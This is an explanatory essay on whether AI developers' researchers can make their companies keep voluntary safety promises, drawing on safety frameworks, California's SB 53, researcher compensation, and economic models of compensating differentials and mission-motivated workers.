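# Can Safety-Motivated Researchers Hold AI Developers to Their Safety Promises?

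## What would it mean for researchers to enforce an AI developer's safety promises?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish safety promises about which dangers they will test their models for, what they will do if a test finds one, and how much of this they will tell the public. For the most part, nobody outside a company can make it keep these promises. So why would a company keep one when doing so means losing money or falling behind a rival?

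One view is that an AI developer's own researchers will make it keep its safety promises. Few people know how to build a frontier model (a model at the leading edge of what AI can do), and the argument is that many of them took the job because they believed in the company's safety mission. If the company breaks its promises, they will leave, some of them for competitors, and it cannot easily hire others like them. The strongest version of the argument is that this threat enforces the promises as a court or regulator would. It makes them credible, meaning that keeping them will be in the company's own interest when the time comes. Nobody has to resign, because managers who can foresee the walkout will keep the promises to avoid it.

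### What the promises are, and who can change them

A safety promise is any public commitment a developer makes about safety, such as devoting a share of its computing power to safety research or agreeing to outside evaluations. The most elaborate kind is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026), the post announcing version 3.0, calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and describes its original principle as if-then. If a model passed a certain capability level, for instance in biology that could help someone make a weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

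In the same post, Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports online, with some redactions, "every 3-6 months". This promise is easy to check because anyone can see whether a report has appeared on time. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm and what safeguards are in place, and gives an overall level of risk.

Other statements are deliberately less binding. Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, "rather than being hard commitments". AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, urges them to keep explanations of their plans distinct from binding commitments. The distinction also matters to employees, who have a much weaker grievance when the company drops a plan than when it breaks a commitment.

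Even a firm commitment offers limited assurance if the company can rewrite it. A separate page from Anthropic (2026) lists every change to the policy, which had eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. In October 2024 the company disclosed there that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy set the interval at six months, to avoid rushed testing. The delay was trivial and Anthropic was open about it, but the same company set the deadline, missed it, judged the miss harmless and extended the deadline.

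Anthropic has some internal checks. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to guard its mission. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger the company's own model adds to what already exists. Since April 2026 the Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. These powers belong to directors and trustees rather than researchers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in current AI governance, objects that Anthropic consulted no affected parties, safety researchers or government bodies before a revision that outside observers called a significant weakening.

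### Are the promises cheap talk?

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it, and critics apply the term to most of what AI developers say about safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and are often not monitored. They broke eight commitments that the White House began collecting from AI companies in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

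These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that does nothing. Their complaint about the commitments' wording is harder to answer, because it is difficult to say what would break a commitment such as "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", other than abolishing the teams.

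Competition adds to the pressure. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a company that slows down loses ground to those that don't, so a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own performance will decay even if everyone involved means well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) provides some evidence of this, reporting that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk and its reviewers mostly share its worries, which is a reason for some caution about its grades.

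Probably the most serious difficulty in enforcing a safety promise is that a company can rewrite the promise before having to keep it, without technically breaking it.

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise still takes risks. A reader's comment on the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, lists several, drawing on experience of voluntary commitments in other industries. The company looks untrustworthy to the public, to regulators and to its employees. If it used the promise to sell a product, it may face claims of deceptive advertising, and if it has public shareholders, they may say that it misled them. The shareholder risk now applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*.

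California's Attorney General is also the one real outside enforcer. The state's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. A developer that has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and trains models using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Only the Attorney General can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each. CoinGape puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026, which is $1 million about every six and a half minutes.

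The law also lets the developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So California enforces only the current promise, and someone else would have to hold a company to what it said two years ago. Even California's enforcement may not last. In late 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, described a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would bar states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans. Anthropic has since said that it will rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state law.

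### Who says that staff can do the job

The fullest statement of the case is Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade. The investor argues that thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary technology company, but that the risk of losing staff is "potentially fatal" for an AI developer. An experienced technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but very few could push the frontier further, and standout researchers were then earning $5 million or more a year. By October 2026, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described pay packages in the hundreds of millions for the most elite. This is some evidence of scarcity, since companies wouldn't pay that much for people they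 could easily replace.

The Brookings piece lists pressing leaders to deliver on their promises as one use of this power, and the investor says this is already happening. The piece also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the budgets, and that when people resign in frustration others take their place, "often with similar ideas". Those replacements may therefore object too.

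One of its examples is from November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave en masse after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board took him back. This shows that AI staff can change a company's decisions when enough of them act together. But they were demanding their boss's return, which doesn't establish that they would do the same over a safety framework.

Wiblin says companies are scared that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Researchers can apply this pressure before they join a company. A candidate with an offer can ask how large the safety team is or whether there is a whistleblower policy, and one who declines can tell the recruiter why. If enough good candidates give a poor safety record as their reason, the company will have trouble hiring.

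The bluntest version of the claim in Curi's account comes from an OpenAI investor rather than a researcher. The investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to retain top talent. This is some evidence, since investors have money at stake, but it is one unnamed person's opinion.

Wiblin gives two reasons why pressure on AI companies has worked as well as it has: the companies fear losing staff, and many people inside them want to do the right thing anyway. A company that keeps a promise might be acting on either, so a kept promise doesn't by itself show that researchers enforced it. It is also unclear why OpenAI has recently supported some regulation. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company toward that position, while a spokesperson said that the company bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology.

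Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts the premise about scarcity. He wrote in November 2026 that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable. Yet he also thinks that companies struggle to make credible promises because nobody inside can enforce them. The two views are consistent if having many valuable researchers who could each quit is not enough to enforce a promise. Alexander therefore wants them to organize in a union or something like one. He adds that honest executives should welcome this, because an employee body that would investigate a broken promise and make a fuss about it gives outsiders a reason to believe the promise.

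### The people, and how they are paid

An AI developer's staff have very different amounts of power. Safety teams study how models go wrong, test them for dangerous abilities and build safeguards, and they are the most likely to know what a safety framework requires. Capabilities researchers make the models more powerful, so the company's competitive position depends most directly on them. Some of them care about safety as much as anyone on a safety team. Other staff, such as product engineers, lawyers and salespeople, may share the safety mission, but the company can replace them much as any other technology company would. A safety-motivated researcher, on a safety team or not, is one who values the safety mission for its own sake and does not work only for the pay.

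It is unclear how many capabilities researchers fit that description. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, relays an Axios report that dozens of employees at the two companies are worried about unreleased models. According to CoinGape's summary of the same report, some researchers would limit access to these models and others would halt further training, though worrying about the models is far from resigning over them.

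The main cost of leaving is lost compensation. OpenAI lists salaries of more than $500,000 a year for some technical roles, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. Equity, meaning a stake in the company, can be worth far more. It may come as restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee meets certain conditions, or as options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Someone with an option to buy at $10 when the share is worth $50 can gain $40 per share before tax.

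The employee comes to own the grant gradually, on a vesting schedule, and the cliff is the first date on which any of it vests. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives the example of 20,000 shares that vest over four years with a one-year cliff. An employee who quits after 11 months gets nothing. The first 5,000 shares vest at 12 months, the total reaches 10,000 at two years, and the employee owns all 20,000 at four years. Terms vary between grants, and Curi counts favorable vesting schedules among the perks that top researchers can get.

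Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash, because there is no open market for them. Employees usually sell through a tender offer, which is an arranged sale. Mint reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in one in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each. OpenAI set a limit of $30 million per person, which around 75 people reached. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, so for many it was the first chance to sell since ChatGPT launched.

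Such sales have become regular. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out at US$14 billion. Two months later, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported that OpenAI had bought back $7 billion of shares from its employees. Anthropic's listing gives its staff a public market for their shares, though employees of newly listed companies often have to wait for a lock-up period to end before they can sell. Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public in 2026.

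### What has to be true

The threat of resignations can make a company keep its safety promises only if four conditions hold for the same people. A safety researcher may care intensely about safety and see the breach first-hand, but the company could ship its next model on time without her. The capabilities researcher whose exit would delay that model may never have read the company's safety framework.

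1. The researchers care enough to leave. Disliking a decision is easy. They have to mind the breach more than they would miss the work, the colleagues and the money, and they have to regard a quiet rewrite of the promise as a betrayal of it.
2. They learn of the breach. Everyone can see that a report is late. If a safety team gets less computing power than the company promised it, perhaps only the team and a few managers will know.
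3. They can afford to go. Unvested shares are a reason to wait another year. Past tender offers work the other way, since a person with several million dollars in the bank can do without the next paycheck, and so does a good offer from another employer.
4. Their loss hurts the company, and by more than keeping the promise would. Hiring a successor takes time, projects slip, knowledge walks out of the door and may turn up at a rival. Against this the company sets whatever it gains by breaking its word, which in a close race could be a great deal.

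## Do researchers accept lower pay for a mission they believe in?

Accepting a lower salary for the sake of AI safety is stronger evidence that a researcher cares about it than saying so. If researchers accept less money to work at a company with a stronger safety mission, the size of the pay cut roughly measures how much they value the mission, and so how much they would mind losing it.

Economists call such a pay gap a compensating differential, the difference in pay that makes a worker indifferent between a job with some attractive or unattractive feature and a job without it. Adam Smith observed that public hangmen earned more because their work was so detestable. Rosen's *The theory of equalizing differences* (1987) surveys the modern theory, much of which he developed.

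### How the pay cut works

*Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams 2015) sets out a simple version of Rosen's model with two kinds of job, clean and dirty. A worker in the clean job can spend C₀. To be just as well off in the dirty job, she would need to spend a larger amount, C*, such that U(C*, dirty) = U(C₀, clean), where U is how well off she is. The difference, Z = C* − C₀, is the extra money she needs to make up for the dirt. Everyone who takes a dirty job gets the same premium, Δw. She takes the dirty job if Δw is more than Z and the clean job if it is less.

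Safety-motivated researchers would rather work at a company that takes safety seriously. Suppose there are five equally able researchers and two AI companies, one careful about safety and one careless. The careless company pays $500,000 a year. To choose it over the careful company, the five researchers would need to earn $10,000, $30,000, $60,000, $150,000 and $400,000 more there, respectively. The careful company has three jobs to fill and wants to pay as little as possible.

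The careful company can lower its salary to $440,000, which is $60,000 less than its rival pays. At that salary, the researcher who would give up at most $60,000 to work there is indifferent between the two companies, and she would go to the rival if the careful company offered any less. She is the marginal worker, meaning the one whose choice a small change in pay would alter, and the amount she would give up sets the pay gap for everyone. The researcher who would have given up $400,000 also gives up only $60,000, and economists call the remaining $340,000 her rent. On average, the careful company's three researchers value working there at about $203,000 a year, more than three times the pay gap.

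So a small pay gap shows only that the least committed person the company needed to hire doesn't care much about its mission. Others at the company may care a lot.

The pay gap shrinks further as the careful company grows. If it wants a fourth researcher and pays everyone the same, it has to raise its salary to $470,000 to attract the one who would give up at most $30,000. The new employee is less committed than the other three, who now give up half as much pay as before.

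The model also assumes that workers and companies know everything relevant about the jobs on offer. This is a strong assumption for a safety promise because, unlike a worker who can see dust in the air, a researcher choosing an employer has to guess whether the company will keep its word three years from now.

### Why ordinary pay data can hide it

Comparing salaries at companies with and without a mission can give the wrong answer if the companies attract people of different ability. Suppose a careful company's researchers are more able than a careless company's. Each could earn $600,000 at the careless company but accepts $540,000 to work at the careful one. The careless company pays its own researchers $500,000. A salary survey would show the careful company paying $40,000 more, even though each of its researchers took a $60,000 cut to work there.

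This is a general problem, because people who can command high pay often give up some of it for better working conditions. Williams describes an early study from 1977, in which the economist Robert Lucas matched data on hourly earnings to official descriptions of jobs. Repetitive work seemed to pay more, as the theory predicts. But jobs that needed physical strength generally paid less, and Lucas suspected that desk workers had some skill his data didn't record.

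*Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market* (Brown, 1980) reviewed this kind of research and found only inconsistent support for the theory. Some estimates were too weak to distinguish from zero, and others had the wrong sign, with the worse job paying less. The most common explanation was unmeasured ability, which is plausible but also makes it easy to excuse a theory that keeps failing its tests. A claim that people accept less pay for a mission needs better evidence than a comparison of average salaries.

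### What happens when the same person gets several offers

Scientists often receive several job offers before accepting one. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) used such offers to compare the salaries that different employers offered the same postdoctoral biologist, so differences in ability between people could not explain the result.

Employers that gave their researchers more room to do science, such as by letting them publish, offered lower salaries. The pattern held when Stern looked only at non-academic offers. But it depended on comparing offers made to the same person, as one would expect if better scientists get both higher salaries and more freedom.

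This is probably the most relevant study to AI researchers, since it concerns highly trained people choosing between research jobs. But some of the biologists may have accepted lower pay because a good publication record would help them earn more later. A company's safety mission mostly benefits other people, so a researcher who takes a pay cut for it is less likely to earn the money back.

### Evidence on employers' social purpose

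The largest body of data comes from Sweden and concerns the environment. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) asked 300 people online to rate the environmental sustainability of 95 economic sectors. They then used official records on the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017 to compare pay in the top-rated fifth of sectors with pay in the rest. The main analysis covers men, because the records include their scores on the army's enlistment tests of cognitive and other skills.

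Workers in the most sustainable sectors earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupation and year. In occupations that exist in almost every sector, the gap was about 13%, ranging from roughly 10% for IT specialists to 19% for human-resources staff. For comparison, teachers in Sweden earn roughly 30% less than comparable workers, and social workers roughly 20% less.

Without the skill measures, ability bias would have made the pay gap look smaller, because workers in the sustainable sectors were more likely to have a degree (38% against 12%) and scored higher on the enlistment tests.

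The pay gap was about 5% for people who worked in both kinds of sector at different times. It was about the same for people who had been at a company just before a mass layoff, many of whom had to move. For people who stayed in one kind of sector throughout, it was nearly 10%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the stayers have stronger preferences. But nobody can observe what a stayer would have earned in the other kind of sector, so 5% is the safer estimate.

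They also tested other explanations for the lower pay. Pay in sustainable sectors didn't grow fast enough to make up for starting lower, even after ten years in a job, and full-time workers there didn't work shorter hours.

Two of the results compare companies rather than whole sectors, so they are more useful for thinking about AI developers, which all belong to one industry. Workers at the companies with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than others in the same industry. Wages were also higher in years when a company received bad press about its environmental, social or governance record. This may be because an employer that damages its reputation has to pay more to keep its staff, but something else, such as rapid expansion, could also raise both pay and criticism in the same year.

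Experiments can control for ability more directly, because the experimenter can randomly choose which workers learn about an employer's good works. Krueger and colleagues cite survey and experimental studies from the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, including Burbano (2016), that found workers would give up some pay for a more sustainable, meaningful or socially responsible employer. They caution that workers in any such experiment may accept less pay because they infer, for example, that a company that is kind to the environment will be kind to them too.

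The evidence makes it likely that many people accept somewhat lower pay for a purpose they believe in. In the Swedish data, the discount is around 4% to 13%. But environmental purpose in the Swedish workforce is very different from safety at a handful of AI companies, whose researchers have unusual skills and unusually large amounts of money at stake.

### What can be seen at AI developers

In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (May 2024), Lazzaro suggested that a company's safety record might be becoming a recruiting advantage. The main example was Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI. He resigned, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic to do nearly the same job. Lazzaro also noted that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they thought it was putting commercial goals first.

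Leike's move is good evidence that one prominent researcher chose his employer partly for its attitude to safety. Lazzaro's article doesn't compare what the two companies paid him, so it doesn't show that he took a pay cut. Lazzaro also reports that OpenAI never gave Leike's team the resources it had promised, so he may have moved partly to get what he needed for his work.

A bigger test came in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to top people at rival companies, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match Meta's salary offers, and treated Anthropic's record of keeping its staff as more notable for that reason.

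The figures on Anthropic's retention come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), and many later articles repeat them. SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. For moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one.

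These numbers can't be evidence that Anthropic's staff turned Meta down, because SignalFire published them on 20 May 2025, before that summer's bidding. They describe people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was a small start-up. Fortune (2025) incorrectly described the 80% as the retention rate for employees "hired over the last two years", a mostly later group.

The retention figures are weak evidence about safety motivation for other reasons too. SignalFire took its data from self-reported LinkedIn profiles, and the figure for Meta covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate profile. DeepMind came within two points of Anthropic. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's lead to researchers' autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of its product among programmers, without mentioning safety. *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), SignalFire's second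 report that August, named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the best at keeping engineers, and people don't join a company like Netflix to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The next annual edition, SignalFire (2026), argues that AI developers are coming to resemble ordinary large technology companies as they grow, with similar sales, finance and legal departments. Its text doesn't update the retention or flow figures for individual AI companies.

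Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, has newer figures. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for every one it lost. The table shows these figures beside SignalFire's.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | Engineers hired per one lost (SignalFire via OODA Loop, August 2025) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per one lost (Zeki Data via Nolan) |
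|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 78% (DeepMind) | 1.17 (Google) | about 2 (DeepMind, third quarter of 2026) |

Anthropic comes first in every column, but its ratio of hires to losses is eight times higher in Zeki's data than in SignalFire's. The two firms count different jobs over different periods, and a gap that large suggests neither figure is very precise. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too new to judge their retention well.

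A ratio of hires to losses also reflects growth more than loyalty. If two companies each have 100 researchers and lose ten in a year, but one hires 200 people and the other hires 20, their ratios are 20 and 2, even though staff were equally likely to leave either company. Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, according to Zeki, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind.

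At that growth rate of 152% a year, at least 60% of the researchers and engineers at the end of a year joined during that year. A developer growing this quickly probably has to hire people who care less about its mission, as in the example of the careful company. A source told Axios that Amodei had expressed concern about new people coming to Anthropic for the money and not the mission (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

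### Why someone might turn down more money

A researcher's refusal of a huge offer is, by itself, weak evidence that she stayed for the mission. The simplest other explanation is the equity she already has. Suppose a researcher at Anthropic holds shares worth $5 million and would have to give them up to accept $20 million from Meta. If she expects the shares to be worth $25 million by the time she can sell them, she does better financially by staying, even if she doesn't care about safety. Axios reports that some researchers did want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible stock-market listing.

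Colleagues also influence where researchers choose to work. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and Nolan reports that two more AlphaFold researchers followed him soon after. Researchers who would leave a company to follow a colleague would presumably also stay to keep working with him.

Prestige also matters, as do the means to do prestigious work. Researchers told Axios that they care deeply about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A recruiter said the motivation was partly money and partly "some ego about changing the world". The desire for prestige is hard to separate from belief in the mission, even in principle. People who believe they can help prevent an AI catastrophe and people who just want to be important will both want to work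 at the company where the most important work happens.

Departures from DeepMind show how hard it is to separate these motives. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta probably wouldn't have come a close second if a reputation for safety were the main attraction. Current and former staff told Nolan that people left for reasons including cash-heavy offers from rivals, low morale and shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

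DeepMind had also restricted publishing, which Stern's biologists would have minded. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher review of research papers, with a six-month embargo on some of the more sensitive ones. Its ratio of hires to losses fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder notes that the decline coincided with the new publication rules. A former engineer complained that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. Researchers seem to resent it when an employer withdraws something they came for. It is unclear how much the publication rules contributed to the decline, because so much else was happening at the time.

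None of these reports isolates how much pay researchers give up because one AI developer is safer than another. To measure that, someone would have to compare several job offers made to the same researcher, as Stern did, and include what she expected each company's shares to be worth. The companies' recruiters may have data like this, but they have little reason to publish it.

### What a researcher loses when the company breaks its promise

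When a company breaks a safety promise, a researcher who took a lower salary because of that promise loses what she gave up the money for. Suppose the careful company in the earlier example still has three researchers but becomes as careless as its rival. The marginal researcher now earns $440,000 for a job that would pay $500,000 at the rival, so she is $60,000 a year worse off than if she had gone there. The most committed researcher has lost something worth $400,000 a year to her.

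How much either of them gains by leaving depends on where they can go. If the careless rival is the only other employer, both gain $60,000 by moving, because neither can get the safety mission back. If another careful company pays $440,000, the committed researcher recovers the full $400,000 by moving. So the threat to leave is much stronger when a safer competitor is hiring, as Anthropic was when Leike left OpenAI. It is weaker if all the main developers relax their promises at around the same time, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute's reviewers say has happened to promises to pause.

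The loss is also smaller if the researcher doubted the promise from the start. Someone who thought it had a 50% chance of being kept would have given up about half as much pay for it as someone who was sure of it, and would have less reason to feel cheated.

Most people probably give up only modest sums for a mission. The Swedish comparison of companies within an industry found a pay gap of 4%, or $20,000 a year on a salary of $500,000. By contrast, the average seller in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale received about $11 million, so a researcher who would forfeit shares by resigning could easily lose more than she had ever given up for the mission.

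The saving is small for the company as well. In Rosen's model, an employer makes a job cleaner only if doing so costs less per worker than it saves in pay. A developer with 1,000 researchers who each accept $20,000 less saves $20 million a year. At its reported revenue in October 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in a little over two hours. Lower salaries won't cover the cost of keeping a safety promise if that means delaying a major model by even a day.

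## How does hiring for a shared mission work, and what does changing the mission cost?

People who believe in a company's mission may accept lower pay, and they may also work harder than the company pays them to. That extra effort could matter a great deal in research, where a manager can't easily tell bad luck from a lack of effort. A company that abandons its mission loses the extra effort, or has to start paying for it, even if nobody resigns.

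*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), by the economists Besley and Ghatak, presents a model that can be used to calculate this cost. Its main examples are schools, charities and government departments, but Besley and Ghatak say the idea also applies to for-profit companies with a social purpose, such as the Body Shop.

### The model

An employer (the principal) hires one worker (the agent) for a project that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success equals the worker's effort, e, so an effort of 0.4 gives a 40% chance. Effort lowers her payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit lowers it by more than the last. The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried.

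Success is worth π to the employer. It is also worth θ to the worker, on top of any money, if she cares about the mission. The value of θ is zero for someone who works only for money, higher for someone with a mission of her own, and highest if her employer shares that mission.

The employer pays a fixed wage, w, and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. The worker has no savings to forfeit, so the employer can't fine her for failure and has to pay her at least a minimum amount. This is called limited liability.

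The worker's expected payoff is e(b + θ) + w − e²/2. A little more effort earns her b + θ per unit and costs her e per unit, so she stops where the two are equal:

e = b + θ

A mission benefit she values at a dollar therefore motivates her exactly as much as a dollar of bonus. The fixed wage doesn't affect her effort, so the employer keeps it at the minimum.

The employer expects to make (π − b)(b + θ) − w. A higher bonus makes success more likely, and each success is worth π − b. But the employer also has to pay the higher bonus in the cases where the project would have succeeded anyway, which happens with probability b + θ. The best bonus balances these two effects, so π − b = b + θ, or b = (π − θ)/2. If the worker values success more than the employer does, this gives a negative number, and the employer pays no bonus. So, as long as she has no better offer elsewhere:

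b = max{0, (π − θ)/2}

When the employer does pay a bonus, effort is (π + θ)/2 and the employer's payoff, before the fixed wage, is (π + θ)²/4.

Suppose success is worth 0.5 to an AI company and 0.3 to one of its researchers. The company pays a bonus of 0.1, she puts in an effort of 0.4, and the company's payoff is 0.16. The company then drops a safety promise, and the value she places on success, θ, falls to 0.1. The company's best response is to double the bonus to 0.2, but her effort still falls to 0.3. Even though she stays, the company's payoff falls by 44%, to 0.09.

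These numbers satisfy the model's assumptions. Besley and Ghatak require π + θ to be less than 1, so that success is never certain. Here the sum is at most 0.8. They also require the minimum wage payment to be small enough for hiring to be worthwhile, which in this example means less than 0.0625. The examples below set it to zero.

### What a better offer changes

In this example, the researcher's payoff falls from 0.08 to 0.045 when the company drops its promise. She stays if the best job she could get elsewhere is worth less than 0.045 to her. If it is worth more, the company has to raise her bonus further to keep her, and economists say that her outside option binds.

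With a binding outside option and no fixed wage, the bonus b must be √(2u) − θ, where u is the value of the outside option. Since u determines b + θ, and therefore her effort, the bonus must rise by as much as θ falls. The table applies this to the same fall in θ from 0.3 to 0.1.

| Value to her of the best other job | Bonus | Effort | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 or less | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.16 → 0.09 |
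| 0.08 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.16 → 0.08 |
| 0.18 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.12 → 0 |

In the last row, the company has to pay her everything that success is worth to it. This happens if another employer, with no mission, values success at 0.6 and competition for staff forces that employer to pay the full amount. A company with a mission can hire in such a market because its researchers get part of their reward from the work. Without the mission, it makes no profit from employing them.

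So breaking a promise costs the company more when researchers have good offers elsewhere. This supports the view that scarce AI researchers have power over their employers, though in the model that power works through pay. No researcher leaves in any of these rows, because the company pays enough to keep her as long as that is worthwhile.

Some evidence from hospitals suggests that outside competition works like this. Besley and Ghatak cite research finding that nonprofit hospitals relied less on performance bonuses for their managers than for-profit ones. As managed care made the American market more competitive, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance.

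### How employers and workers find each other

Besley and Ghatak then let employers and workers choose each other. They look for a stable matching, in which no employer and worker could both do better by leaving their current partners and making a deal together. They prove that in any stable matching, employers hire workers who share their mission.

The reason is that a well-matched pair has more to divide. With the numbers above, a company and a researcher who share a mission get 0.16 and 0.08, or 0.24 in total. If they have different missions and θ is only 0.1, they get 0.09 and 0.045, or 0.135 in total. If a careful company has hired a researcher who loves speed, and a fast company has hired one who loves caution, both companies and both researchers could gain from a swap.

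If workers' outside options are the same, the mission-driven employers that pay the smallest bonuses get the most effort. Their workers already believe in the mission, so they work hard without large bonuses.

Actual hiring is much messier than in the model, where everyone can see everyone else's type, workers are equally able and searching for a job takes no time or money. An AI company can't observe how much a candidate cares about safety, and a candidate who wants a well-paid job has an incentive to exaggerate it.

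### Choosing a mission to suit the staff

So far the employer's mission has been fixed, but Besley and Ghatak also consider an employer that can choose it. They represent the mission as a number, x, between 0 and 1. For an AI company, 0 might mean releasing models as fast as possible and 1 might mean extreme caution. The employer and the worker each have an ideal value of x, and each loses half the squared distance between that value and the one the employer picks.

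If the employer can write the mission into an enforceable contract, it should choose the midpoint between its own ideal and the worker's. Suppose the company's ideal is 0.2 and the researcher's is 0.8. Success under its ideal mission is worth 0.5 to the company, and success under the researcher's ideal is worth 0.3 to the researcher. If the company follows its own ideal, the value of success to the researcher, θ, is only 0.12, and the company's payoff is about 0.096. If it compromises on 0.5, the value of success to the company falls slightly to 0.455, but θ rises to 0.255 and the company's payoff rises to about 0.126.

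A company with no interest in safety for its own sake might therefore adopt a safety mission because the mission makes researchers cheaper to motivate. This is one reason not to infer much about executives' beliefs from the missions they announce.

### Why mission-driven organizations resist change

An ordinary business makes any change that increases its profit. In the model, a mission-driven employer must also consider how the change affects its workers, because its payoff depends on π + θ. It should accept a change only if π rises by more than θ falls.

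In the earlier example, θ fell by 0.2. To make up for this, dropping the safety promise would have to raise the value of success to the company from 0.5 to 0.7, an increase of 40%. This threshold is the same when an outside offer sets the researcher's pay. Besley and Ghatak use this result to explain why public bureaucracies often resist reforms that make financial sense.

The result is close to the claim that staff can enforce a company's promises, but it depends heavily on the size of θ. A drop of 0.2 is large compared with a π of 0.5. The Swedish workers in the previous section gave up about 4% of their pay to work for a greener company in the same industry. If most AI researchers value a safety promise about that much, a modest commercial gain would outweigh their disappointment.

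The harm from changing the mission may also be temporary. Besley and Ghatak point out that morale can fall when an organization changes direction and then recover as it hires people who like the new direction. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who described recruiting staff with congenial values as a strategy for changing an organization. A company that doubles its staff every year can do this quickly without firing anyone.

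Outside funders can also force a change of mission. Besley and Ghatak consider a donor who offers a charity money to alter its mission, and conclude that the charity will become less productive because its workers will care less about the work. Investors in an AI company are in a similar position, but they can offer enough money to make up for a lot of lost motivation.

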